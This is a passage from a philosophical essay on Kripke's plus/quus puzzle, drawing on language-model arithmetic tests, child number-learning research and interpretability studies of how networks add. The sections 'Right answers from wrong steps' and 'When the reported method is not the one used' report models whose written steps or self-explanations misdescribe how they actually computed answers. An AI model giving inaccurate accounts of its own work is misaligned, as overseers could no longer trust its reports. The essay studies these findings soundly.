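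Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, concluded that Ross's argument fails, and Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defended it against Dillard and others. If Ross is right, no physical system could mean addition, however well it performed, so we don't need to test Tally. If the argument fails, something about Tally could still make it an adder, and we have to ask what its answers can show about that.

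### Sums longer than those in training

Tests of real networks show that the sceptic's alternatives are not always far-fetched. Barman and colleagues further trained several existing language models on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a certain length. They tested each model on new sums, some of the same length and some slightly longer, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was correct. The table gives some of the results.

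| Network | Help given | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | none | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | none | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | digits aligned | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Lucie-7B | none | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Lucie-7B | extra numerical information | 30 digits | 99% | 34% | 8% |

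The help with alignment consisted of labels that showed each digit's column but gave no information about carrying. For Lucie-7B, the researchers added a description of each number's size and digits to the text, and trained the network to keep track of such details. Both kinds of help made the networks better at slightly longer sums, but accuracy still fell well below its earlier level.

An observer who had tested Lucie-7B only on numbers of up to 30 digits would have found it right about 99% of the time. The simplest explanation would have been that it could add. We reason similarly about people, because someone who can add five-digit numbers on paper can usually add six-digit ones. With Lucie-7B, this reasoning would have led the observer to a false prediction about 31-digit numbers. A good record within the range of training is therefore weak evidence about what a network will do outside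 it.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The researchers asked some networks to carry out a rule in writing, one digit at a time. At each step, the network had to add the last digit of each number and any carry, put the last digit of the result at the front of the answer so far, and drop the digits it had used. For 95 + 17, the first step is to add 5 and 7, write 2 and carry 1. The second is to add 9, 1 and the carried 1, write 1 in front of the 2 and carry 1 again. No digits are left, so the final carry goes in front to give 112.

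Qwen3-32B wrote all the steps correctly for only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote zeros where the digits of the answer should have been. Its last step would have given 100,000, but it correctly answered 96,460. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its last written step. The carries it wrote were right about half the time, which is no better than always writing the same digit.

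So Qwen3-32B seems to have found most of its answers in some way other than the steps it wrote down, and we would have to look inside the network to learn how. Different methods can compute the same function, but the result matters for Halbach and Horsten's proposal that a speaker's adding procedure helps to fix the meaning of number words. A finite list of correct answers fits both a general procedure for adding and a collection of shortcuts that work only up to a certain length. If a network doesn't reach its answers through the steps it writes down, those steps don't show which it uses.

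### What a collapse shows

The results don't show that Lucie-7B means a function that matches addition up to 30 digits and differs from it beyond that, because networks can fail on long sums for reasons that have nothing to do with what "plus" stands for.

Long numerals are hard to handle, apart from any difficulty with addition. A person adding 35-digit numbers in a line of text, without paper, would easily lose track of which digits belong together. The column labels raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums from 0 to 34 percent without giving any information about how to add, so much of the trouble must have been in keeping the digits aligned. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't separate the ability to handle long numerals from the ability to add.

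Their experiment with word problems supports a similar point. Qwen3-32B read a problem and wrote a formula for its solution, then used the formula on a second problem with the same structure. It found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 second problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. The formulas were correct in all these cases, so the larger numbers must have caused the additional errors.

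Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to get gradually worse as the task gets longer, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it hasn't learned one. Qwen3-32B scored 90 percent at five digits and 39 percent at 35 with the rule supplied. A fixed chance of slipping at each digit would have brought it down to about 48 percent, so slips could account for most of the decline. Lucie-7B fell from 99 to 14 percent on numbers one or two digits longer, far more than the few points such slips would explain, so whatever it had learned to do evidently depended on the length of the numerals.

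Even so, this would make Lucie-7B a poor example of someone who means quus. A person who meant quus would answer 5 to "68 + 57", think 5 was right, and reject 125. A network that gives a wrong 31-digit sum might still accept the correct one when shown it, or reject its own answer when asked to check the last digit. On Jackman's account, its failures would then be mistakes about addition. The published scores don't show whether the networks would do either.

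The experiments were also limited to networks with publicly available weights, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The networks had no calculator or other tools, and the researchers switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 networks reason at length before answering. A system that could write and run a short program would easily handle 35 digits, but we would then have to decide whether to count the program as part of the system. Ross imagines a device that fetches each answer from elsewhere in a sealed envelope and hands it over unopened, and he denies that this device adds.

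### If the record keeps growing

The records discussed so far are fixed and finite, but some results in learning theory suggest that a record that keeps growing might do better. In this theory, a learner receives one piece of data after another and makes a new guess each time. It learns in the limit if its guesses eventually become correct and then stay the same, even if it can't detect when that has happened.

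Suppose an observer knows that by "plus" Tally means either addition or one of the functions like quus, which agree with addition when both numbers are below some limit n and otherwise give 5. Suppose also that Tally never makes a mistake about the function it means, and that the observer will eventually see its answer for every pair of numbers. She will then settle on the right function if she guesses addition until she sees an answer that conflicts with it. If Tally means addition, she is right from the start. If it means one of the other functions, a conflicting answer will appear at some point. That answer leaves only finitely many possible values of n, and later answers rule out all but one.

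This depends on which guess she tries first. Another observer might always guess that n is just above the largest number so far. Her guess would fit the data equally well at every stage, but if Tally means addition, the second observer will keep changing her guess forever and never be right.

Barman and colleagues discuss the same idea for claims about all numbers. A learner can assume that such a claim is true until it finds a counterexample, so it changes its mind at most once. They also tested this method by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive, with instructions to assume so until it came to one that wasn't. The instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew longer.

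Learning in the limit doesn't let an observer know, at any particular time, what Tally means. The first observer's guess of addition may be final, or the next answer may overturn it, and she can't tell which from the data so far. She will also never see an answer for every pair, since some numerals are too long for Tally to take in. If we assume that Tally never makes a mistake about its own function, the sceptic can no longer call an answer a slip.

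Barman and colleagues think the main problem is that the theory assumes words keep the same meaning as the data accumulate. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes this so. If "plus" might have meant quus in yesterday's sums and addition in today's, the two sets of answers don't belong to a single function, and the observer can't find out which function Tally meant yesterday by collecting more answers.

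## How do psychologists tell what a child means by number words?

Psychologists also have to work out what someone means from a finite record. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but can't do anything else with the words. So psychologists ask children to use number words with groups of real objects, and study their mistakes as well as their right answers.

### Asking for five toy cars

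The standard test is the give-a-number task, which Karen Wynn used in the early 1990s. *Early number word learning* describes a version in which the experimenter puts a pile of plastic cars and a puppet in front of a child and asks her to give the puppet one car. If she succeeds, the experimenter asks for two, then three and so on, going down by one whenever she fails. A two-knower is a child who gives two cars correctly at least two times out of three but can't do the same with three cars. A child who can give five cars at least two times out of three counts as a cardinal-principle knower. The cardinal principle is that the last word of a count is the number of things counted.

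Children go through these stages in order. A two-knower correctly gives one or two things when asked, but gives a handful for any larger number, even if she can recite many more number words. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) report in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* that children spend roughly a year learning the first three or four number words one at a time. Then, at about three and a half, they suddenly seem to understand all the other number words they can recite.

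A child who fails the task for "four" may still know something about the word. When Wynn asked such children to point to "four balloons", they chose a picture with several balloons over a picture with few. They showed no such preference when she replaced "four" with the made-up word "blicket". *Recognition of small numbers in subset knowers* found that children below the final stage could, as a group, recognise set sizes they couldn't yet produce, although one-knowers struggled with three and four.

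The task can also make children seem to know more than they do. This version stops at five, so if we say that a child who passes understands "eight" and "fifteen", we are assuming she would go on in the same way.

### From "three" to the rest of the list

Susan Carey proposed an explanation of the sudden change. On her account, a young child links each of the first few number words to a mental picture of a small set, such as one item for "one" and two items for "two". The child can check whether "two" applies to some toys by pairing them with the items in the picture. The child has also memorised a list of number words, but the later words are placeholders, with a position in the list and no exact meaning.

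The child then notices that the two series match. When she moves one word along the list, the set grows by one thing. Carey (2004) argues that the child generalises from this to the rest of the list: if a number word refers to sets of n things, the next word refers to sets of n + 1. Carey calls this process bootstrapping, because it gives the child concepts that she could not have built from the ones she had before. (The child is generalising from a few examples here, not using the axiom of induction.)

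### A child whose numbers go round in a circle

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that Carey's principle doesn't pick out the natural numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the words from "one" to "nine" and know what the first three mean. Both twins draw Carey's conclusion. Fran then learns to count in the usual way, but a parent teaches Jan that after "nine" comes "none", and then "one", "two" and so on again.

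| Cookies on the plate | Fran's answer | Jan's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | "three" | "three" |
| 9 | "nine" | "nine" |
| 10 | "ten" | "none" |
| 11 | "eleven" | "one" |
| 21 | "twenty-one" | "one" |

The twins give the same answer for every plate of one to nine cookies. Jan follows Carey's principle just as Fran does, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But Jan has only ten numbers, and her zero comes after nine, which breaks the first axiom of Peano arithmetic.

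Rips and colleagues say this differs from Kripke's puzzle about "plus", in which a sceptic compares two definite functions and asks which one a speaker means. When the twins draw Carey's conclusion, neither knows the word "ten" or the use of "none" as a number word, so they aren't choosing between two ways of counting, and "the next word" has no definite meaning for them after "nine".

Three further conditions would solve the problem. The first word must not come after any other, no two words may have the same next word, and we must be able to reach every word in the list from the first by repeatedly taking the next. But Rips and colleagues argue that a child who understood these conditions would already have the concept of natural number and would not need Carey's inference. The third condition would not satisfy Thoralf either, since "reach" has to mean "reach in finitely many steps".

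### Whether "two" could also mean twelve

Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that the story of the twins leaves the meanings of the small number words too vague. The story specifies only that "two" refers to a property of collections with two objects, which could be having two objects or having either two or twelve. In their view, children learn that "two" means exactly two before they understand counting. They then learn that the last word of a count gives the size of the collection, and they conclude only after that that each word means exactly one more than the word before. A child who reasons this way would not end up with Jan's system, in which "one" also covers eleven.

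Margolis and Laurence answer the objection that a child's behaviour doesn't prove that she means exactly two by saying that it revives Kripke's general doubt about meaning, which applies just as much to "cat". If a child has never been to Australia, her behaviour doesn't rule out that she would call Australian chickens cats. They also deny that a child needs to know the axioms of arithmetic to think about numbers, just as we can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

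Margolis and Laurence suggest that children get their exact concepts of small numbers from an innate number module. They describe it as a small network that receives signals from the part of the visual system that tracks individual objects. One object activates a node for one, and a second object activates a node for two, which switches off the node for one. Each node represents its number because that number of objects reliably activates it. This gives a theory of reference for the first three or four numbers, but the meanings of the others still depend on the child's inference.

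Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, changed the example to answer this reply. Jan now learns and keeps the ordinary meanings of "one" to "nine", but her parent teaches her that "ten" comes after both "nine" and "nineteen". She says "ten" for twenty cookies and "eleven" for twenty-one. Rips and colleagues argue that this still fits the principle, because if a word applies to a number, the next word applies to that number plus one.

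Margolis and Laurence could argue that "ten" should mean exactly one more than nine, which can't be twenty. But a child can use this to rule out the loop only if she understands "one more" for sizes she has never dealt with. Rips and colleagues ask how she would know that adding one thing always produces a new size, since she might find it more plausible that we eventually run out of things to add. They also cite evidence that real children know little about larger numbers at this stage. For some time after learning to count, children asked to estimate without counting may say "five" for sets of six, eight or ten things.

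### A learner that prefers short programs

Piantadosi and colleagues designed a computer learner to show how a child could consider cyclic systems and still arrive at ordinary counting. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. The learner builds these programs from basic operations, such as checking whether a set has one, two or three members, removing an object, finding the next word in the counting list, and running the program again on a smaller set.

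The program for ordinary counting returns "one" if there is one object. Otherwise, it removes an object, finds the word for the remaining set, and returns the next word. Given three ducks, it removes two, reaches "one", and then moves along the list to "two" and "three". A program that cycles after five needs an extra rule to return "one" whenever the word for the remaining set is "five".

The learner compares programs by Bayes' rule:

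P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The last term is the program's probability before any data. It is higher for shorter programs and lower for programs that call themselves, such as the counting program. The other term measures how well a program predicts the words the learner hears. In the main simulation, the list had ten words, and the researchers assumed that a speaker uses the right word 75 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. A word therefore has a probability of 0.775 if the program predicts it, 0.025 if it predicts a different word, and 0.1 if it makes no prediction. The learner does better with no meaning for "seven" than with a wrong one, which is why it can behave like a two-knower.

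The researchers simulated up to 1,000 pairs of words and sets. They took the frequency of each number word from English transcripts of speech to children aged 20 to 40 months, in which "one" is much more common than larger numbers. As the data increased, the learner went through the one-knower, two-knower and three-knower stages and then switched to the counting program, which was the most probable program after 200 pairs. The timing of the switch depended on the penalty for repetition, which the researchers had to choose. With no additional penalty, the learner switched too early, roughly after the one-knower stage.

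Cyclic programs did badly because they were longer and gave the wrong words for larger sets. But when the researchers labelled the sets in a cycle of five, the same learner adopted the cyclic program. So it could represent both systems, and which one it adopted depended on the data.

However, a cycle longer than any set in the data would make no wrong predictions, so the learner could reject it only for being more complicated. Its complexity depends on the vocabulary we start from, as with Lewis's proposal about natural meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues gave the learner no basic operation for cycles because they had no evidence that young children find cycles easy. They acknowledge that such evidence would change their predictions.

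The learner also starts with an operation that finds the next word. Piantadosi and colleagues admit they haven't explained how a child learns that the next word is always new. If "one" came after "fifty", the counting program would itself produce a cycle. They suggest that a child who has met fifty new words in a row would find it simplest to expect another.

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, accept that Piantadosi and colleagues' learner connects the words "one" to "ten" with the right set sizes in roughly the way children do, but question whether this is bootstrapping in Carey's sense. The learner switches to counting when the simpler programs can no longer explain enough of the data. Piantadosi and colleagues had already noted one difference from Carey's account, that their learner doesn't draw an analogy from the first few words.

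### Does every number have a next one?

If Carey is right, a child who can give any number in her list should also know that when one thing is added, the next word in the list gives the new total. Psychologists test this by, for example, putting four toy frogs in a box, adding another, and asking whether there are now five or six.

In *To infinity and beyond*, Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016) tested whether 100 children aged four to seven could add one to every number they could count to, and whether they knew that all numbers have a successor. Children didn't know either until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after learning to count sets accurately. Cheung and colleagues conclude that understanding successors can't cause the earlier leap in the give-a-number task. A child could count correctly for years without noticing that adding one object always moves the count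 to the next number word.

Children might learn about successors from the way number words are built. Schneider and colleagues tested children aged three and a half to six and a half who spoke Cantonese, Slovenian, English, Hindi or Gujarati. The rules for forming number words are harder to see in Hindi and Gujarati, and children who spoke these languages did worse at both counting and finding successors. In almost every language tested, children who had mastered the counting rules also tended to know more about successors.

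Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, used invented numbers to test whether children count by rules or only from memory. They told 86 children aged three to six that "blicky" comes after "nineteen" in the Blicky language, then asked what comes after "blicky-seven". Children who said "blicky-eight" can't have been remembering a list, because nobody had ever recited one to them. The children correctly answered 42.5 percent of the questions about invented numbers and 47.1 percent of those about English numbers, although more than half of them couldn't count to 20. Eighteen children never gave a correct answer for an invented number.

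But a child could answer these questions with a circular rule, because the same nine words, "one" to "nine", follow "blicky" just as they follow "twenty" or "thirty". Only the new word that then replaces "blicky" keeps the whole count from repeating. Sullivan and colleagues also asked what comes after "blicky-nine", but they had planned from the start to leave those answers out of the analysis.

Children's knowledge of successors can also depend on how we ask. *What counts?* tested 136 children aged three and a half to six and found that even those who reliably knew the effect of adding one object struggled when the same idea was presented as a sum. *Everything is Infinite* (2023) reports interviews with 112 American children aged four to seven. More of them agreed that we can always add one to a number than agreed that numbers never end.

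A child who says that numbers go on forever may mean that they repeat in a cycle. Rips and colleagues quote a 1991 interview in which a child aged six years and two months said that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. When the interviewer asked whether numbers have an end, the child replied that everybody says they "go on and on because you start over again". The interviewer learned about the cycle only by asking what came after the largest number the child had named.

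### Cycles, extra numbers and the children's answers

A plate of eleven cookies is enough to distinguish Jan's original system from ordinary counting, and twenty are enough to reveal the cycle in her revised one. We can't test for very long cycles this way, so we have to ask general questions, such as whether counting ever returns to a number already used. A clear "no" is evidence against cycles of any length, if the child understands the question as we do.

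None of these questions would reveal a non-standard model, because successors in such a model never run out or loop back. A child whose numbers included c could correctly say that we can always add one and that numbers never end, and she would answer the questions about cookies and frogs just as a child with only the standard numbers would. Rips and colleagues mention non-standard models only in a footnote, to illustrate how hard it is to specify the natural numbers and nothing else.

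The tests also assume that the child's use of a word won't change at some size nobody will ever test. This assumption is reasonable in psychology, where researchers want to know which of the ideas children actually have is guiding a particular child. They know a great deal about those ideas from testing many other children, who perceive objects in much the same way and make similar mistakes.

We have no such background knowledge about Tally. We can't ask it for five toy cars, but we could teach it invented numerals and see how it continues them. If it continued them correctly, then like Piantadosi and colleagues' learner, we might infer that it was using the simplest rule that fits. But which rule is simplest depends on which operations are basic for Tally, and a network might learn cycles more easily than children do.

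## Does the inside of a trained network show what its number terms mean?

We can follow a network's calculation much more closely than we can follow what happens in a child's brain as she works out a sum. The network's developers have a complete record of its parameters and can observe or change what any part of it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to look for the procedures that networks have learned. Since a finite list of Tally's answers fits both addition and functions like quus, we might hope that the procedure behind the answers shows which function Tally computes.

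### Adding on a circle

Early work in this area used modular addition, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113, where the correct answer to 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30 percent of all possible pairs. It memorised these and at first did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it answered almost all of those correctly too.

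The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Suppose we space the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly around a circle. Adding the angles of two numbers then gives the angle of their sum, and going all the way round has the same effect as subtracting 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, on which numbers lie along a line. The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle, and combines them by two rules from school trigonometry:

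cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores every possible answer n by taking the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of n. The correct answer has a difference of zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. But on a single circle, the numbers on either side of it would score about 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adding up the scores. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

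To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from the network, and its answers became no better than chance. When they instead removed the other possible circles, which the network did not seem to need, it did slightly better than it had with nothing removed.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another procedure. These networks also place numbers on circles, but they take the midpoint of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding the line. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and call the one that adds angles the Clock.

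The Pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network therefore needs several circles. One such network got 32.8 percent of its sums right when the researchers left it with a single circle, and 91.4 percent with three. They could tell the two kinds of network apart because a Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Small changes in a network's design could determine which procedure it learned.

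Both kinds of network compute the same function, which we can check completely because there are only 59 × 59 sums. We can learn how they add by looking inside them, but not from their answers alone. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different procedures also depends on how much detail we include when we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general description intended to cover the various networks that add in this way.

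### How language models add

A position on a circle gives a remainder but not a size, so a network that does ordinary addition also needs information about size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older language model that they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. For 15 + 93, some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Other parts raised the scores of all even numbers, or of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. The correct answer got the highest total score. About halfway through the network's 48 layers, the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

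Zhou and colleagues trained a network of the same design only on sums. It was less accurate and showed no sign of these periodic features. When they gave it the number representations that GPT-2-XL had learned from ordinary text, it answered every test sum correctly.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a less orderly process in four language models that had no extra training on sums. They looked at individual neurons, units that each produce a single number. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every answer in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the networks neither follow a general algorithm nor simply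 recall memorised sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account of three mid-sized language models. They report that these models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, and propose that the models add by a version of the Clock procedure. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 follows its own simple rule, but ten such neurons, one for each last digit, together give a position on a circle.

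Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons working together in this way in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had shown that the model represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't answer by moving around that circle. It does the addition with parts that it also uses for ordinary sums.

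The researchers copied part of the network's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the network tended to answer February. In the other direction, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the relevant part of one layer, that perform much of the computation. Switching these off reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent.

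The network represented the months as a circle but didn't use the circle for the addition. To tell what a network does with a representation, we have to not only find it but also change it and see what happens to the answer.

A component may also have more than one use. According to *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), networks that learn both addition and subtraction can use some of the same components for both. Someone who studied such a component only during addition might conclude that it stood for addition.

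### Why remainders cannot tell 7 from 107

The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B respond to the sum in repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group of neurons with the same period in effect records the remainder from dividing the sum by that period. The table compares two numbers using four of these remainders.

| Number | Divided by 2 | Divided by 5 | Divided by 10 | Divided by 100 |
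| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 107 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Two numbers that differ by 100 also leave the same remainders when divided by 20 and 50, because all six periods divide 100. If the network had only these remainders, it could not distinguish the two numbers.

Feucht and colleagues saw an effect of this kind when they copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The network became more likely to answer both 14 and 114, and in some cases 114 was the more likely of the two. They suggest that the network doesn't need to keep track of hundreds when it works with months, because the sums are always small.

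Llama-3.1-8B doesn't just add modulo 100, because it usually gets ordinary sums above 100 right. Other parts of it must supply the information that addition modulo 100 loses. Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed some neurons with longer periods. A period of 1,000 would separate 7 from 107 but not from 1,007, and a rough measure of size like the one in GPT-2-XL would separate all three. To find out which function a network computes, we therefore have to understand how its parts work together.

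### When the reported method is not the one used

Asking the network how it adds would be much easier. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened when researchers asked a version of Claude, the company's system. To add 36 and 59, the network uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them ends in 5.

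When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating them internally.

The method Claude described and the method it used give the same answer, so the mismatch between them doesn't show that Claude means something other than addition by "plus". Halbach and Horsten's argument doesn't require speakers to know how they add, either. But the mismatch makes a network's explanations poor evidence of its procedure. If Tally told us that it adds one column at a time and carries, we would expect it to add numbers of any length that it can read. It might instead be relying on estimates that are only good enough for short ones.

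### More than one explanation of the same network

Even full access to a network may not let us settle on one account of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every acceptable explanation of some very small networks. One had learned exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and otherwise gives 0. This is the same as adding modulo 2.

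One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To find out which steps a network takes, researchers can look for a circuit, which is a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. They can also start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps. The match is perfect if changing those neurons always affects the answer as the algorithm predicts.

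Neither approach gave a unique result. The XOR network had 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Starting from two possible algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. When they increased the network's two middle layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations they found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

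These networks were tiny, and the results may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear in larger networks. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve it, because an explanation that needs one more neuron than another isn't obviously wrong.

The explanations all agree that the network computes XOR and differ only about how it does so. With addition, though, two explanations might agree on every sum we have tried but predict different answers for longer numbers. We can run the network to see which is right, but only on numbers short enough to fit in its input. Some differences between explanations are easy to test, as the comparison of Clock and Pizza networks shows.

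### A circuit that adds or adds one too many

Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1. This was harmless for their purpose, but in arithmetic such a swap can change which function we say a device computes.

A device can add two four-digit binary numbers modulo 16 by dropping any carry beyond the fourth digit. Each digit is a high or low voltage on its own wire. We can read high as 1 and low as 0, or the other way round.

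| | First input | Second input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltages | high, high, low, low | high, low, high, low | low, high, high, low |
| High read as 1 | 1100, which is 12 | 1010, which is 10 | 0110, which is 6 |
| Low read as 1 | 0011, which is 3 | 0101, which is 5 | 1001, which is 9 |

On the first reading, the device adds 12 and 10 and gives 6, because 22 is 6 modulo 16. On the second reading, it takes 3 and 5 to 9. This is no accident. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a four-digit binary number x gives 15 − x, so on the second reading the result for a and b is

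15 − ((15 − a) + (15 − b)) = a + b − 15,

which is the same as a + b + 1 modulo 16. The voltages are the same on both readings, so we could know everything about the device's wiring and still not know which function its designer had in mind.

The operation on the second reading has the same structure as addition modulo 16, with 15 in the role of zero, since a + 15 + 1 equals a modulo 16. So it is just a copy of addition, like the even numbers in the first section, as long as we also reinterpret zero and successor to match. It is a real alternative to addition only if something else has already settled that 0011 stands for three.

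Counting could settle this. Suppose we attach a counter that starts with all four voltages low and advances one step whenever a marble falls into a box. If we read high as 1, the counter shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is the number of marbles, but if we read low as 1, it shows 15, 14, 13 and so on. Someone who saw the adder connected to this counter would have good reason to prefer the first reading, but that reason would come from how the counter responds to marbles, not from the adder.

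*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from a real network. Researchers had found it much harder to understand the inside of networks that multiply modulo a prime than of networks that add. When they looked for circles with the numbers spaced as they are for addition, they found a mixture of every possible circle. If we rearrange the numbers to suit multiplication, only a few circles remain.

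The rearrangement replaces each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, the first five powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 is 5 modulo 7. The network adds if we label its internal states with exponents and multiplies if we label them with the original numbers. We say it multiplies because we already know what its input and output symbols stand for.

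The same applies to research on language models. Feucht and colleagues looked for periodic features by training simple formulas to recover each sum from the network's internal state, using the correct sums as targets. This can show that the state changes with the sum, but the researchers had to interpret the symbols in "6 + 8 =" themselves to know the sum.

### Which codes we should allow

If we could use any code to read a device's output, every device would compute almost anything. A device that only copied its two inputs would count as adding if we let the pair "3, 5" stand for 8, although the reader would be doing the addition.

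A code can even make an impossible task look easy. Suppose we number all computer programs and give each number a new numeral, which ends in 1 if the program eventually halts and in 0 if it runs forever. We could then tell whether a given program halts by looking at the last digit of its numeral, although no procedure can decide this for every program. Nobody could work out the right numeral for a program without already knowing whether it halts.

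We can exclude this code by requiring a procedure that takes the numeral for any number and gives the numeral for the next. If the halting code had such a procedure, we could decide whether any program halts by counting up from the numeral for 0 to the program's number and looking at the last digit. The requirement also ensures that the remaining codes agree about which functions are computable, because we can translate between any two of them by counting up from 0 in both at once until we reach the numeral we are translating.

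But this requirement doesn't rule out the second reading of the adder, because it is still easy to find the next numeral when we read low as 1. Any code for only sixteen numbers meets the requirement, since we could list all the numerals in order. We could also require the same code for inputs and outputs, which would exclude the copying device but still allow both readings of the adder.

The requirement doesn't exclude the notation that uses fractions and integers for non-standard elements either, since finding the next element is easy there too. To exclude it, we would have to add that counting up from zero reaches every numeral in finitely many steps, and Thoralf would again question "finitely many".

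### Looking for quus inside a network

The inside of a network can give us evidence about sums we haven't tried. Suppose we agree on what Tally's numerals stand for and have never asked it about numbers as large as 57. If Tally computes quus, something inside it must treat numbers of 57 or more differently from smaller ones. We might find a part that checks for these larger numbers and changes the answer to 5. If we find instead that Tally treats numbers above and below 57 in the same way, we have good reason to expect it to answer 125 for 68 + 57.

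Looking inside a network can also help us decide which of its answers are mistakes. Feucht and colleagues examined questions about months that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. When they copied the network's internal state into an ordinary sum, they got the correct total (here, 10 + 20 = 30) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases the network had added correctly but gone wrong when it converted the total to a month. We can therefore trace the error to the conversion step rather than suppose that the network was correctly computing some strange function of months. Kripke's sceptic could still ask why that step counts as an error, but we can answer by comparing it with what the network does in other cases, as Jackman suggests we do with people.

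If we looked inside Tally and found that it used the same parts to add and carry in every column, we would have reason to think that its procedure applies to numbers of any length, even if it runs out of space for very long ones. If we found a collection of rules that each cover a limited range, like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, nothing inside Tally would be evidence for addition over its rivals beyond those ranges. Their study and the others on language models dealt with short numbers, so we can't tell from them which of these we would find in a system that can add much longer ones.

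### Why the non-standard numbers leave no trace

Looking inside Tally helps much less with non-standard models. We would find no part of Tally that represents a non-standard element such as c, but most ordinary numbers aren't represented either, and we still take "every number" to cover them.

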